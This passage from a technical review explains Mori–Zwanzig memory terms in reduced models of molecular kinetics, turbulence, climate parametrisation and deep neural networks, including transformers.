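and stop the integral at a cutoff time after which the memory kernel K is practically zero. With time steps of length Δt, the recursion becomes

Kₙ = [T′ₙ − T′₀Tₙ] / Δt − K₁Tₙ₋₁ − K₂Tₙ₋₂ − … − Kₙ₋₁T₁

where primes again denote time derivatives. Having found K up to the cutoff, one runs the equation forward to times for which there are no data.

These equations have no noise term because the counts average over molecules in equilibrium within each group. A noise term is needed if every simulation starts in B1. The chance of being in A after one step is then 0.1 instead of 0.05. The noise term is this excess of 0.05, which falls to 0.0375 at the next step and is multiplied by 0.75 at each step after that.

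Sartore and colleagues point out that the recursion cannot improve on the measured matrices within the period the data cover, since K is computed from those matrices. Widder and Schilling made the same objection to Mori's equation. The recursion's practical benefit is extrapolation beyond that period, which one can test on the example by computing how long a disturbance takes to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

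This relaxation time is −n / ln λ for a lag of n steps, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For two states, λ is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put, minus 1. The full chain has λ = 0.9 and relaxes in 9.5 steps. The merged matrix for one step has λ = 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 and relaxes in only 6.2. The following table shows how the prediction improves if one uses a longer lag without memory, or keeps single steps and adds memory matrices up to the same lag:

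| Longest lag used, in steps | Relaxation time without memory | Relaxation time with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

A model with twenty steps of memory gives a better answer than a memoryless model with a lag of fifty steps. It also preserves the time resolution, whereas the memoryless model cannot describe what happens within each fifty-step interval.

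The memory matrices must cover enough time steps, however. If they are cut off at the tenth step, where they have shrunk to a tenth of the first correction, the predicted relaxation is still 8 per cent too fast. Sartore and colleagues applied the same one-tenth cutoff to a chain of four states merged into two. When jumps within and between the groups were equally likely, the relaxation time was 9 per cent too short with memory and nearly half the true value without it. When jumps between the groups were five times as likely as jumps within them, the kernel decayed faster but began about twenty times larger, and the error with memory rose to 27 per cent. Memory can therefore be important even when its kernel decays quickly.

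### How much simulation memory saves

Lorpaiboon, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory*, tested the idea on AIB₉, a chain of nine identical amino acids that switches between a left-handed and a right-handed helix. They extended the recursion from relaxation times to other quantities, such as the average time to reach a target state and the committor. Their model had 18 states, and long reference simulations put the inverse of the switching rate between 50 and 60 nanoseconds. The estimate entered this range at a lag of about 0.5 nanoseconds without memory, but a lag of 0.05 nanoseconds was enough when it was divided into five steps linked by memory terms.

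Each trajectory could in principle be ten times shorter, but both estimates used the same 6,910 trajectories of 20 nanoseconds, so no simulation time was actually saved. The gain from including memory also depended on the quantity being estimated, and was only slight for the committor.

Dominic, Sayer and colleagues (2022), in *Building insightful, memory-enriched models*, report a much larger saving in simulation data, up to a factor of a thousand. They tested a very small peptide, the WW domain, and human argonaute, a protein that uses a short piece of RNA to recognise matching messenger RNA. *Critical role of backbone coordination in the mRNA recognition* sorts argonaute's configurations into 81 states, merges these into four so that a person can describe them, and uses a quasi-Markov state model to account for the memory that merging creates.

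Memory helps less if the states are already good. Sartore and colleagues analysed a 300-microsecond trajectory of villin with about 30 folding events. They described each configuration by 42 distances between parts of the chain, reduced these to five combinations, sorted the configurations into 547 small states, and merged those into 12. Simply counting transitions at a lag of 10 nanoseconds already reproduced how most of the 12 populations changed. Adding memory up to 10 nanoseconds barely changed the relaxation times and mainly improved the results for two badly defined states. Using the raw counts up to 100 nanoseconds and a memoryless model afterwards worked better still, but requires trajectories at least that long.

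They then cut the trajectory into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds and obtained similar results, even though villin takes about 2 microseconds to fold. The pieces covered the whole route because the original trajectory had already crossed between the folded and unfolded states many times. Without such a trajectory, researchers would first have to find suitable starting structures, because memory corrects for the merging of states but cannot supply parts of the route that no simulation visited.

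### Noise in the later memory terms

The recursion subtracts numbers that are nearly equal, so small errors in the counts become large errors in the memory. In the three-state example, suppose that sampling error raises the measured two-step return probability from 0.82 to 0.825, while every other matrix is exact. An error of this size is typical for an estimate based on about 6,000 independent observations. The memory terms for returning to A change as follows:

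| Steps | Exact memory term | Term with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | −0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 0.0066 |

A single error enters three successive terms, multiplied by about 1, −1.75 and 0.75. These factors are close to those of a second difference, so the same problem arises as when differentiating a noisy autocorrelation function twice. The three contributions nearly cancel over a long prediction, unless the cutoff falls between them.

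Error distorts later terms more because they are smaller. By the tenth step the exact term is 0.0005, a tenth of the assumed error. Longer lags also leave fewer independent pieces of trajectory to average over, as Weare and Dinner note. Including later terms therefore adds mostly noise, but cutting them off too early loses the tail of the memory. For villin, Sartore and colleagues set the cutoff at the time after which the entries of the memory matrix only fluctuated around zero.

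Adding memory terms can even produce a wrong answer that looks correct. In a simple model with three energy valleys and a known transition rate, Lorpaiboon and colleagues found that memory overcorrected at some lags, making the transition appear too slow. The curve was flat near its maximum and could be mistaken for a converged result. Adding terms at a fixed total lag did not remove the error, because this only divided the same short history more finely. The researchers recommend extending the total lag until the answer stops changing.

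One remedy is a time-convolutionless equation, which Dominic and colleagues use to avoid the memory matrices. It replaces the sum over the past with a single transition rule that changes with the time since the start and eventually becomes constant. For the three-state chain, this means dividing each measured matrix by the previous one. The ratio of the ten-step to the nine-step matrix gives a relaxation time of 8.9, slightly better than the 8.7 from ten steps of memory. The ratio is also sensitive to noise, but once it has settled, many successive estimates should agree, and an averaging procedure lets Dominic and colleagues use short, noisy trajectories. *Memory unlocks the future of biomolecular dynamics* (2023) likewise treats insufficient sampling as a central obstacle for models with memory.

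### More states or a longer memory

Weare and Dinner contrast these models with the traditional use of the Mori–Zwanzig equation for one or a few coordinates. With so few variables, the description usually misses some slow motions, which produce a long memory that is hard to estimate, like the kernels lasting up to 10 microseconds in one-coordinate folding models. With many states, or many basis functions (smooth functions that can replace sharply bounded states), the description can include most slow motions directly. The remaining memory then decays quickly, and most of the correction comes from the first term beyond the Markov term.

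Insulin molecules form pairs that must separate before the hormone can act. A model of this separation, built from 45 structural measurements, needed only one memory term. It estimated that separation takes about 100 milliseconds, using 5-nanosecond trajectories that totaled 94 microseconds. It needed so little simulation mainly because it combined many short runs started along the separation route, which a memoryless model also does.

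Adding states means estimating more transition probabilities from the same data. A model of villin with 12 states has 144 transition probabilities, while one with 547 has about 299,000. The 300-microsecond trajectory contains 1.5 million recorded configurations, or about five for each possible transition in the larger model, though most transitions between dissimilar states never occur. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Gregory Bowman nevertheless prefers thousands or tens of thousands of small states for comparison with experiments, because all configurations within a small state should produce nearly the same signal. He accepts that a model with 50,000 states is hard to read, and uses merged models for interpretation.

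If the small states really are memoryless, the transition probabilities between groups can be calculated correctly without any kernel. Sartore and colleagues multiply the large matrix by itself first and then merge the result into groups. For the three-state chain, this gives the correct two-step return probability of 0.82. For villin, the procedure did not fully match the simulation because even the 547 small states had some memory. The quasi-Markov model, which does not assume that the small states are memoryless, did better for the badly defined groups.

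O'Connor and Huang expect future models to combine better states with explicit memory, because they think no choice of states will remove memory completely. Another option, delay embedding, defines a state by the last few observations instead of only the latest one. In the three-state chain, "in B, having just left A" would then be a separate state, and the two-step return probability would be exact. But each past observation included adds more variables, which works against the purpose of a reduced description. Weare and Dinner want the two methods compared on a range of large systems to find out which needs less data and which depends less on the modeller's choices.

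## Fluid and climate models with learned memory terms

Models of weather, oceans and industrial flows divide space into grid cells and store the average of each quantity in each cell. These averages are the resolved variables. Eddies and clouds smaller than a cell are among the discarded variables, but they still affect the averages, because a fluid carries its own momentum and its equations of motion therefore contain products of velocities. Suppose air moves at 1 metre per second in half of a cell and at 3 in the other half. The average speed is 2 and the average squared speed is 5. In a cell where all the air moves at 2, the average squared speed is 4, but a model that stores only the average speed represents both cells identically.

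Fluid modellers have to express the missing part in terms of the stored averages, which they call the closure problem. Climate modellers call their solutions to it parametrisations. Using a finer grid instead usually takes too much computation. Freitas, de Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, note that the number of variables in a full simulation grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Raising the Reynolds number tenfold therefore requires about 180 times as many variables. Eddies also come in a continuous range of sizes, and the largest discarded ones change almost as slowly as the smallest resolved ones. Without a gap between these time scales, modellers cannot expect to drop the memory.

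### Optimal prediction

Optimal prediction forecasts the average behaviour of a system whose initial state is only partly known, using an assumed probability distribution for the unknown values. The simplest version replaces the true rate of change of the resolved variables with its average given their values. This keeps only the Markov term of Zwanzig's projection. In 2000, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman brought the Mori–Zwanzig formalism into this field by showing that it describes the exact average, including the memory that the simplest version leaves out.

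Without this memory, the forecast does not decay. In the earlier example of two coupled oscillators, the average force on the first at position q is −q − q/(1 + q²). A single oscillator under this force conserves its energy, so its amplitude stays constant. In the full system, the first oscillator's frequency varies slightly from run to run because the second's starting state is unknown. The runs drift out of step and their average shrinks. For instance, two oscillations of equal amplitude with frequencies 1 and 1.2 cancel after two and a half periods of the slower one, while the memoryless forecast is still at full amplitude.

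Chorin, Hald and Kupferman, in *Optimal prediction with memory*, added methods for computing the missing memory term, but these start from the full equations. Someone who has only data and needs only the average forecast can avoid computing the memory kernel. *Kernel-based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (2020) points out that the solution of the averaged Mori–Zwanzig equation is a regression function, which one can estimate by fitting the future value directly to the present one. However, this takes a separate fit for every lead time and gives only averages. Simulating individual trajectories step by step requires a rule for the next step that depends on past states as well as the present one.

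### Regression as a choice of projection

Learning that memory from data requires a computable projection. Zwanzig's conditional average needs many examples of every combination of resolved values, which is impractical with more than a few variables. Mori's linear fit needs much less data but is often too crude. To provide options between the two, Lin, Tian and colleagues (2022) treat any regression as a projection in *Regression-based projection for learning Mori–Zwanzig operators*. A regression replaces a quantity with the best-fitting function of the resolved variables from a chosen family, such as lines, polynomials, splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces) or neural networks. Fitting the same family to the fitted values returns the same function, so the projection P satisfies P² = P. This holds only approximately for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so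 shrinks the fit a little more with each repetition.

The data consist of many short stretches of a trajectory. Let g0, g1, g2 and so on be the successive resolved values in each stretch. The memory terms then follow one at a time:

1. Fit g1 as a function of g0. The fitted function f0 is the Markov term.
2. Predict g2 as f0(g1), and fit the error of this prediction as a function of g0. The result, f1, is the first memory term.
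3. Predict g3 as f0(g2) + f1(g1), and fit the remaining error as a function of g0. The result, f2, is the second memory term.

Fitting continues until further fits are practically zero, and the remaining error is the noise term. With linear fits, the procedure reduces to the recursion used for molecular states. Each memory term is the part of the leftover error that the regression predicts from a value one step further back. Lin and colleagues call this the generalised fluctuation–dissipation relation, and their procedure satisfies it by construction.

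The choice of regression can create memory even when no variables are hidden. Suppose a quantity cycles through 1, 2 and −3, so that each value determines the next. The best-fitting line through the origin predicts that the next value will be −0.5 times the present one. Fitting the line's errors to the value before the present one gives a memory weight of −0.75. A quadratic curve passes through all three pairs of successive values, so a quadratic regression leaves no error and no memory.

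When a variable is missing, no regression on the present value can be exact. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that settles into a repeating cycle. If we observe only one of the variables, most of its values have two possible successors, depending on which part of the cycle the system is in. Any regression gives a single prediction between the two, and the memory and noise terms must account for the difference.

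### Forecasts of a chaotic system from one variable

A harder test is the model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles one of two centres and switches between them irregularly. Lin and colleagues recorded only x, a million times at intervals of 0.01, and compared five regressions. Without memory, all five had nearly the same one-step error, and their longer forecasts reproduced little beyond the average of x. With memory, the mean squared one-step error was about 0.2 for a linear fit and about 0.02 for a neural network with only two hidden layers of five units each. Most of the improvement came from the last 2 time units of history, or about 200 past values.

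A more flexible regression removed the memory in the three-value cycle but revealed more of it in the Lorenz system, because there y and z really are missing and affect x nonlinearly. The memory terms became negligible after 2.35 time units with the linear fit and after 4.69 with the other four regressions.

The long-run forecasts differed even more:

| Regression | Forecast with memory |
|---|---|
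| Linear in x | Oscillates briefly, then settles at the average |
| Linear in the powers of x up to the fifth | Oscillates briefly, then settles at the average |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | Switches between the two centres, but not chaotically, and sometimes grows without limit |
| Spline | Begins to look chaotic, but sometimes gets stuck in fast oscillations |
| Neural network | Resembles the true chaotic motion, with no such failures observed |

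The second and third methods use the same powers of x but step them forward differently. The linear method predicts each power separately, from a weighted sum of them all, while the polynomial method predicts only x and computes the other powers from it. A linear forecast settles at the average of each power, so x tends to 0 while x² tends to a positive number, and no actual state has both values.

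By mean squared error, the linear forecasts nevertheless beat the others beyond about 0.3 time units. This measure has a weakness: it favors forecasting the average once a chaotic system has become unpredictable. The average then gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of x, while a realistic trajectory that is no longer correlated with the true one gives twice that. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared the distributions of predicted and true values, and the nonlinear regressions did much better in that comparison.

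### Forecasts from a coarse grid

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes unstable flame fronts and is closer to the closure problem, because its unknown varies in space. Lin and colleagues solved it on 128 grid points and kept every fourth point, which gave the models 32 values. They used up to ten memory terms, one time unit apart. In this system, small errors grow by a factor of e in about 12.6 time units.

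For comparison, a coarse simulation solved the equation on the 32 points alone, as if nothing were missing. It departed visibly from the true solution after about 20 time units. A fully connected neural network with memory departed sooner. A convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every position, stayed accurate for longer than the coarse simulation and reproduced the long-run distribution of values almost perfectly. Memory reduced the one-step error of every model, with the largest percentage reduction for the convolutional network.

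The coarse simulation is a weak baseline because it has no correction for the missing points, whereas the networks were trained on 100,000 time units of the full solution. The difference between the two networks shows that memory does not make up for an unsuitable regression. In both the Lorenz and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky experiments, the test data came from the same equation with the same parameters and a different initial state. The gain held for these new trajectories, but nobody tested it on a system that behaves differently.

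### Memory terms and delay embedding

Delay embedding, already mentioned for molecular states, is a simpler way to use the past. Here it means feeding several past values to one regression. The two methods predict the next value as follows:

Memory terms: f0(g(n)) + f1(g(n−1)) + f2(g(n−2)) + …

Delay embedding: h(g(n), g(n−1), g(n−2), …)

Unlike a sum of memory terms, the function h can contain products of values from different times. Delay embedding also fits all its terms at once, whereas the Mori–Zwanzig procedure adds them one by one without revising earlier ones. This second difference matters even for linear fits. In the repeating sequence 1, 2, −3, any three consecutive values add up to zero, so the next value is minus the sum of the present and previous ones. Delay embedding with two values therefore finds the weights −1 and −1 and makes no error. The first two Mori–Zwanzig weights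 are −0.5 and −0.75. The mean squared error is 3.5 with the first alone and 0.875 with both, and removing the rest takes further terms. Lin and colleagues note that their Lorenz models use hundreds of memory terms, far more than delay embedding would need.

Any sum of memory terms is also a possible choice of h. With unlimited data and perfect training, delay embedding should therefore predict the next step at least as well. In practice it did not always do so. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Lin and colleagues gave both methods convolutional networks with the same total number of parameters and the same history, and obtained these one-step errors:

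| Values of history | Squared error with memory terms | Squared error with delay embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ |

With ten values, delay embedding gave the better forecast at the first step, but the memory terms did better after roughly ten steps. Lin and colleagues suspect that the larger regression needs more data or gets stuck during training, but they leave the exact reason open. Combining the methods, by adding memory terms to a regression that already receives past values, further improved the convolutional network.

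Many models that cite the Mori–Zwanzig formalism use something closer to delay embedding. *Learning Reduced Systems via Deep Neural Networks with Memory* (Fu, Chang and Xiu, 2020) assumes that the memory fades after a certain time, then trains one network to predict the next value from all values within that time. *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from step to step. Lin and colleagues object that nothing makes the recurrent network's memory satisfy the fluctuation–dissipation relation, and that not every model with memory is a Mori–Zwanzig model.

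The distinction matters little for forecasting, where models can be compared by their errors. It matters when interpreting the learned terms as the influence of the discarded variables, because many combinations of weights can give similar forecasts. The relation selects one combination for each projection. But it does so by definition, as Widder and Schilling argued for Mori's kernel, so satisfying it is not evidence that a model is accurate.

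### What happens to the noise term

Lin and colleagues set the noise term to zero in their forecasts, although a clear error remained after they fitted all the memory terms. They also tried drawing independent Gaussian numbers at each step but found the results unsatisfactory. The true noise comes from discarded variables that evolve continuously, so its successive values are correlated. They consider how to model it for an arbitrary system an open problem. *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023) also ignores the noise. It applies linear and nonlinear versions of the method to pressure readings from a few sensors near a flat plate and a flared cone.

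In *Interpretable learning of effective dynamics for multiscale systems*, Menier, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) justify dropping the noise on the grounds that it vanishes if the whole history of the resolved variables is known and dissipation erases the initial state of the discarded part. The two-variable example at the beginning satisfies this condition, since the influence of b(0) shrinks by 40 per cent per step and is more than 27,000 times smaller after 20 steps. Small eddies damped by viscosity may come close to satisfying it, but the noise from an oscillator bath at a fixed temperature does not weaken over time. Menier and colleagues build the condition into their model by making every hidden memory variable decay exponentially, much like the added variables that replace an exponential kernel. They do not test whether the discarded variables of a given system behave this way.

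### Particles carried by turbulence

Tian, Lin and Livescu found in *Regression-based projection for learning Mori-Zwanzig operators for isotropic turbulence* that nonlinear regressions can also improve on linear ones in turbulence, depending on their complexity. Freitas and colleagues applied the method to tracers, idealised particles that drift with the fluid. Their resolved variables are the positions and velocities of 8,000 particles at a time, and they discard the fluid between the particles. The regression is a graph neural network in which each particle receives information from its neighbours, and from their neighbours, over five rounds. It uses only relative positions and velocities, so adding a constant velocity to the whole flow does not change the predicted accelerations.

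The model advances in steps of 0.01 Kolmogorov times, where the Kolmogorov time is the characteristic time of the smallest eddies. One network computes each particle's acceleration from the particles' current arrangement, and five more add corrections from earlier arrangements, reaching back 0.25 Kolmogorov times. Freitas and colleagues trained the networks one after another, freezing each before starting the next. The training data came from a full simulation on a grid of 256 points in each direction, with about 32,000 tracers. During training, the model ran for only five steps at a time.

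They then ran it for 10,000 steps and compared statistics not used in training. Particles in turbulence occasionally undergo extreme accelerations, for instance near intense vortices. The model without memory strongly underestimated how often this happens. Three memory terms improved the result, and five brought it close to the full simulation over several powers of ten in probability. The five-term version also reproduced how pairs of particles separate and how groups of four become stretched, though it slightly overestimated the number of pairs that separate unusually fast.

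This is good evidence that the version with memory works better, but the reason is less clear. The memoryless model has one network and the full model has six, so some of the gain may come from the extra networks rather than from the past velocities. Also, over an interval as short as a quarter of a Kolmogorov time, the difference between earlier and present velocities mostly reflects the recent acceleration, which is not among the resolved variables. Adding the acceleration to those variables might replace part of the memory, just as adding velocity to the description of a mass on a spring removes its memory.

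Freitas and colleagues drop the noise term, so the same starting history always leads to the same trajectories. They argue that the memory terms carry the systematic influence of the discarded fluid. The realistic spread of accelerations suggests that the motion of thousands of interacting particles is irregular enough without added noise. The gain persisted in runs 2,000 times longer than those used in training. But all the data come from one type of flow at one Reynolds number, about 87 (measured on the scale of intermediate eddies). This flow has the same statistics in every place and direction. Freitas and colleagues present flows near walls and particles with inertia as future applications.

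### Rain in a climate model

The evidence for climate models is weaker. In *Multiscale stochastic parameterization with deep Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2025), Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues presented a proof of concept with SPEEDY, a simplified global atmosphere model with cells about 333 kilometres wide. Their training data were ten simulated days from 80 regions, computed on a 1.5-kilometre grid that can represent individual storm clouds. They divided these regions into patches about the size of a SPEEDY cell and measured how much temperature and humidity varied within each patch at eight heights. They then trained small neural networks to predict this variation from the patch averages, surface pressure and terrain, using the present state and the two previous ones, six hours apart.

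Every six hours, the coupled model multiplies the predicted variation by a new Gaussian random number and adds the result to SPEEDY's temperature and humidity. If the predicted variation is 0.5 degrees, for example, the correction is usually within half a degree in either direction. Nathaniel and colleagues thus use noise whose successive values are independent, the kind that Lin and colleagues found unsatisfactory. The memory affects only the size of the random corrections. This is a loose use of the formalism, whose memory term describes how past values of the resolved variables directly change their future values.

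The combined model ran stably for ten years and kept a realistic seasonal cycle. This is useful because learned parametrisations often make climate models unstable. The typical error in average rainfall, measured against satellite-based data, fell from 1.69 to 1.55 millimetres per day, or 8 per cent. The largest improvements were over the Pacific Ocean, but the model did poorly over tropical forests.

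An earlier method without memory, trained on the same fine-grid simulations, had reduced the rainfall error by about 17 per cent. Nathaniel and colleagues attribute their smaller gain to a lack of fine-tuning. They did not run their own model with the memory switched off, so the memory's effect is unknown. The ten-year run goes well beyond the ten days of training data, and the comparison uses real observations, but neither shows whether the correction would still work in a warmer climate, where clouds may respond differently to the same large-scale conditions.

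## A neural network with layers in place of time

In the fluid models, neural networks learned to supply a memory term for some other system. A network can also be the system itself, with its layers in place of time steps. Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, derive the exact equation for this case. They write a network of L layers as

X(n+1) = Fₙ(X(n)) + ξ(n)

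Here X(0) is the input, X(n) is the vector of activations after n layers, and Fₙ is the computation of the next layer, typically a matrix multiplication followed by a fixed nonlinear function. A modeller may add random numbers ξ(n) to that layer's output, but in an ordinary network they are zero.

The full vector X(n) has the Markov property because it is the next layer's only input. If the layers also add random numbers, the property still holds as long as the numbers added at different layers are independent. If a network used the same random numbers at two layers, one could infer them from the earlier layers, and knowing those layers as well as X(n) would improve the prediction of the next layer.

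A description that keeps only some neurons, or a few combinations of them, usually loses this property for the same reason as in the two-variable example, but here every layer has its own coefficients. Suppose that a affects b with a factor of 0.2 at one layer, b keeps 0.6 of its value at the next, and b affects a with a factor of 0.5 at the one after. The memory weight is 0.06, as before. If the middle layer instead erases b, the weight is zero, and if it multiplies b by 1.5, the weight is 0.15. The kernel therefore depends on which two layers it connects, not only on the distance between them. A network with 32 layers has 496 such weights for each pair of variables, whereas a system with constant rules would have 31. The statistics of the activations also change from layer to layer, so the fluctuation–dissipation theorem does not hold in its simple equilibrium form.

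### The layer-wise equation

Because the layers are nonlinear, Venturi and Li follow functions of the activations, as Mori and Zwanzig followed functions of a physical state. They start at the output with the readout q₀, the function that turns the last layer's activations into the network's output, for example a weighted sum. Then q₁(x) is the expected output if the activations one layer earlier are x, q₂(x) is the same for two layers earlier, and so on. The last function, q_L, gives the expected output for each input.

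An operator Gₙ turns qₙ into qₙ₊₁. Without added randomness, it composes qₙ with a layer, so that q₁(x) = q₀(F(x)), where F is the last layer. With added randomness, it also averages over the random numbers. Like the Liouvillian, Gₙ is linear even though the layer is not.

Each layer has its own projection Pₙ onto a set of allowed functions, with Qₙ = 1 − Pₙ for the remainder. Splitting qₙ into these parts gives

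qₙ₊₁ = Gₙ Pₙqₙ + Gₙ Qₙqₙ

The remainder follows a rule of its own:

Qₙ₊₁qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ₊₁Gₙ Pₙqₙ + Qₙ₊₁Gₙ Qₙqₙ

Applying this rule repeatedly removes the remainder at every layer except the starting one, just as repeated substitution removed b. The result is

qₙ₊₁ = Gₙ Pₙqₙ + Gₙ Σ Φ(n,m) Pₘqₘ + Gₙ Φ(n,0) Q₀q₀

where the sum runs from m = 0 to n − 1 and

Φ(n,m) = QₙGₙ₋₁ ⋯ Qₘ₊₁Gₘ

The terms are, in order, the Markov term (which Venturi and Li call the streaming term), the memory term and the noise term. Φ is the orthogonal dynamics, with one factor for each layer. Eric Darve and colleagues derived a similar discrete equation in 2009 for systems that follow the same rule at every step, and the new version allows a different rule at each layer.

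The noise term comes from the part of the readout that the projection cannot represent, not from the random numbers ξ, and it vanishes if the readout is an allowed function. Because n counts layers back from the output, the "past" functions in the memory term belong to later layers. Venturi and Li derive a matching equation, running from input to output, for the probability density of the activations. Neither equation follows the activations for one particular input, as an equation for the latents of a sparse autoencoder would have to.

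### What memory means here

A network with one neuron per layer gives a simple example of the memory term. Its last layer computes tanh(x), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and the readout returns this value unchanged, so q₁(x) = tanh(x). If the allowed functions are straight lines, the best approximation between −1 and 1 is 0.844x. This is the Markov term, and the memory term is the remainder, tanh(x) − 0.844x, which comes from the curvature of tanh. When the previous layer produces 0.5, the true output is 0.462, the sum of a Markov term of 0.422 and a memory term of 0.040. When the previous layer produces 0.9, the Markov term is 0.759 and the memory term is −0.043.

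A deep network without memory is therefore equivalent to a shallow one. If linear functions suffice at every layer, a single weighted sum of the first layer's outputs can replace all the later layers. Venturi and Li see this as a way to compress networks. With this projection, the nonlinear work of the later layers appears as memory, so a large memory term is not a defect.

Allowing polynomials of higher degree as well as linear functions can shrink the memory. For smooth functions such as tanh, the error falls exponentially with the degree. But the number of polynomials grows quickly. A layer with 20 neurons has 21 independent polynomials up to degree one, 231 up to degree two and 1,771 up to degree three. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 501,501 up to degree two.

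### The two-layer example

Venturi and Li demonstrate the equation on a network with two layers of 20 neurons each, trained to reproduce a wavy function of one variable. The network had no added randomness. They projected onto linear functions plus a constant, and since the readout is a weighted sum, the noise term was zero. During training, they held the entries of the second layer's weight matrix to at most 0.1. The part of q₁ that the projection missed was then 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ times the size of the readout function q₀, measured by the square root of the integrated square. Dropping this part would reduce the number of parameters from 480 to 61.

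The result depends heavily on the limit of 0.1. For small inputs, tanh is almost a straight line. In the one-neuron network, with the last layer changed to tanh(wx), the memory grows with the weight w as follows:

| Weight w | Memory relative to the readout q₀ | Memory relative to q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 37% | 26% |

The relative size of the memory also depends on what it is divided by. At a weight of 0.1, q₁ is a tenth as large as the readout, so dividing by the readout makes the memory look ten times smaller than dividing by q₁, the function the projection is meant to approximate. Venturi and Li's figure uses the readout, and they do not report the size of q₁, so it is unclear how much this choice affects their result.

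They acknowledge the main limitation, that "there is no guarantee that the MZ memory term is small" if one trains a deterministic network without constraints on its weights. The example shows that memory can be small. But a two-layer network has only one memory term, so the example cannot show that memory fades over many layers.

### When memory fades with depth

For deeper networks, Venturi and Li give a sufficient condition for neglecting memory terms that reach across many layers. The condition is that the operator QₙGₙ₋₁, which inserts one layer into a function and then removes whatever the projection can represent, is a contraction. This means that it multiplies the size of every function by at most some fixed number below 1. Φ is a product of such operators, so if each one at least halves the size, ten layers reduce it by a factor of at least 1,024.

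This condition is demanding because it must hold for every function. Small weights do not ensure it, even though they made the memory small in the example. The one-neuron layer tanh(0.1x) squeezes the interval from −1 to 1 into one from about −0.1 to 0.1. If a function oscillates rapidly inside the small interval and is zero outside it, inserting the layer spreads the oscillations over the whole large interval. This makes the function's norm about three times larger, and subtracting a straight line hardly changes it. The operator is therefore not a contraction, even though a smooth readout loses almost nothing to the projection here. Venturi and Li note that their figure of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ is for one function and is not the operator's norm.

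Random noise can enforce the condition for any weights. Suppose each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1 before an independent, uniformly distributed random number is added to it. For a layer with 100 neurons and inputs that fill a region of volume 1, Venturi and Li calculate that noise between −0.55 and 0.55 after the first layer reduces the squared size of any function by a factor of at least 10,000. Deeper layers need more noise. For very wide layers, the required range approaches ±0.5 after the first layer, ±1.5 after the second and ±10.5 after the eleventh, where it is far wider than the range of the layer's own output.

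The proof compares volumes. In the example, the noise fills a 100-dimensional box with sides of 1.1, whose volume is about 13,800, while the inputs fill a volume of 1. Functions of the noisy activations have a large size partly because their size is computed by integrating over this large box. Inserting the layer turns them into functions on the smaller region of inputs, so their size falls even if their values stay the same. Suppose a neuron's output is always close to 1 or −1. Noise of ±0.55 cannot change its sign, so a function that returns the sign still gives 1 or −1 for each input, yet its squared size falls by a factor of more than 10,000. The theorem therefore bounds an integral over all possible states, not the typical effect of memory on real inputs.

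Noise can also help adapt a trained network to a new function. In another small experiment, Venturi and Li trained a network with two layers of five neurons on one function, then kept its internal weights and adjusted only the noise distribution and the output weights. The average output then approximated a different function. They used noise of at most ±0.4, less than the ±0.5 that their contraction result would require.

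The theory provides an exact equation, a sufficient condition for fading memory, and demonstrations on very small networks. Nobody appears to have measured the memory terms in a large trained network.

### Skip connections

Most current language models are transformers, which differ from these networks in two important ways. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for the position of each token. A layer usually does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it to the old value through a skip connection:

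new vector = old vector + update

The exact equation still applies, because Fₙ can be any function of the full state. But the noise theorem does not cover this case as it stands, because it assumes that each layer's output stays between −1 and 1, and repeated additions can take the vector outside any fixed range.

Skip connections also tend to make memory last longer. In the two-variable example, b kept 60 per cent of its value at each step, so 0.6 per cent was left after ten steps. If a skip connection carries b forward and each layer's update removes 5 per cent of it, 60 per cent is left after ten layers. A late layer can then read information that an early layer wrote to the discarded variables. Memory fades only if the layers erase this information or never use it.

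Chang (2026), in *From Embeddings to Dyson Series*, describes the same structure in the language of quantum physics. If the operators V₁, V₂ and V₃ give the updates of three layers, their combined effect is

(1 + V₃)(1 + V₂)(1 + V₁) = 1 + V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₂V₁ + V₃V₁ + V₃V₂ + V₃V₂V₁

Each term is a route through the network. In V₃V₁, for example, the third layer acts on what the first layer added, bypassing the second. Three layers have eight routes, and 32 layers have more than four billion. Memory arises when a reduced description omits something on a route that bypasses several layers. The full description has no memory, because the full vector at each layer contains everything the routes carry.

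The expansion resembles the series physicists use for a system under repeated interactions, but a transformer's operators depend on the activations, so they change with each input. Chang acknowledges this nonlinearity and offers the comparison as a common language for the two fields, without claiming an exact correspondence.

### History over depth and position

The other difference is attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer. At each layer, every position receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from itself and the earlier positions. The full state at a layer therefore consists of the vectors at all positions, and the vector at one position is a reduced description even if one keeps every number in it.

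In a model that generates text, earlier positions affect later ones but never the reverse, so following a single position through the layers does not by itself create memory. If the projection sets the other positions to zero, their whole influence enters through the noise term, as in the two-variable example without the factor 0.2. A projection that instead estimates the earlier words from the current vector would generally create some memory.

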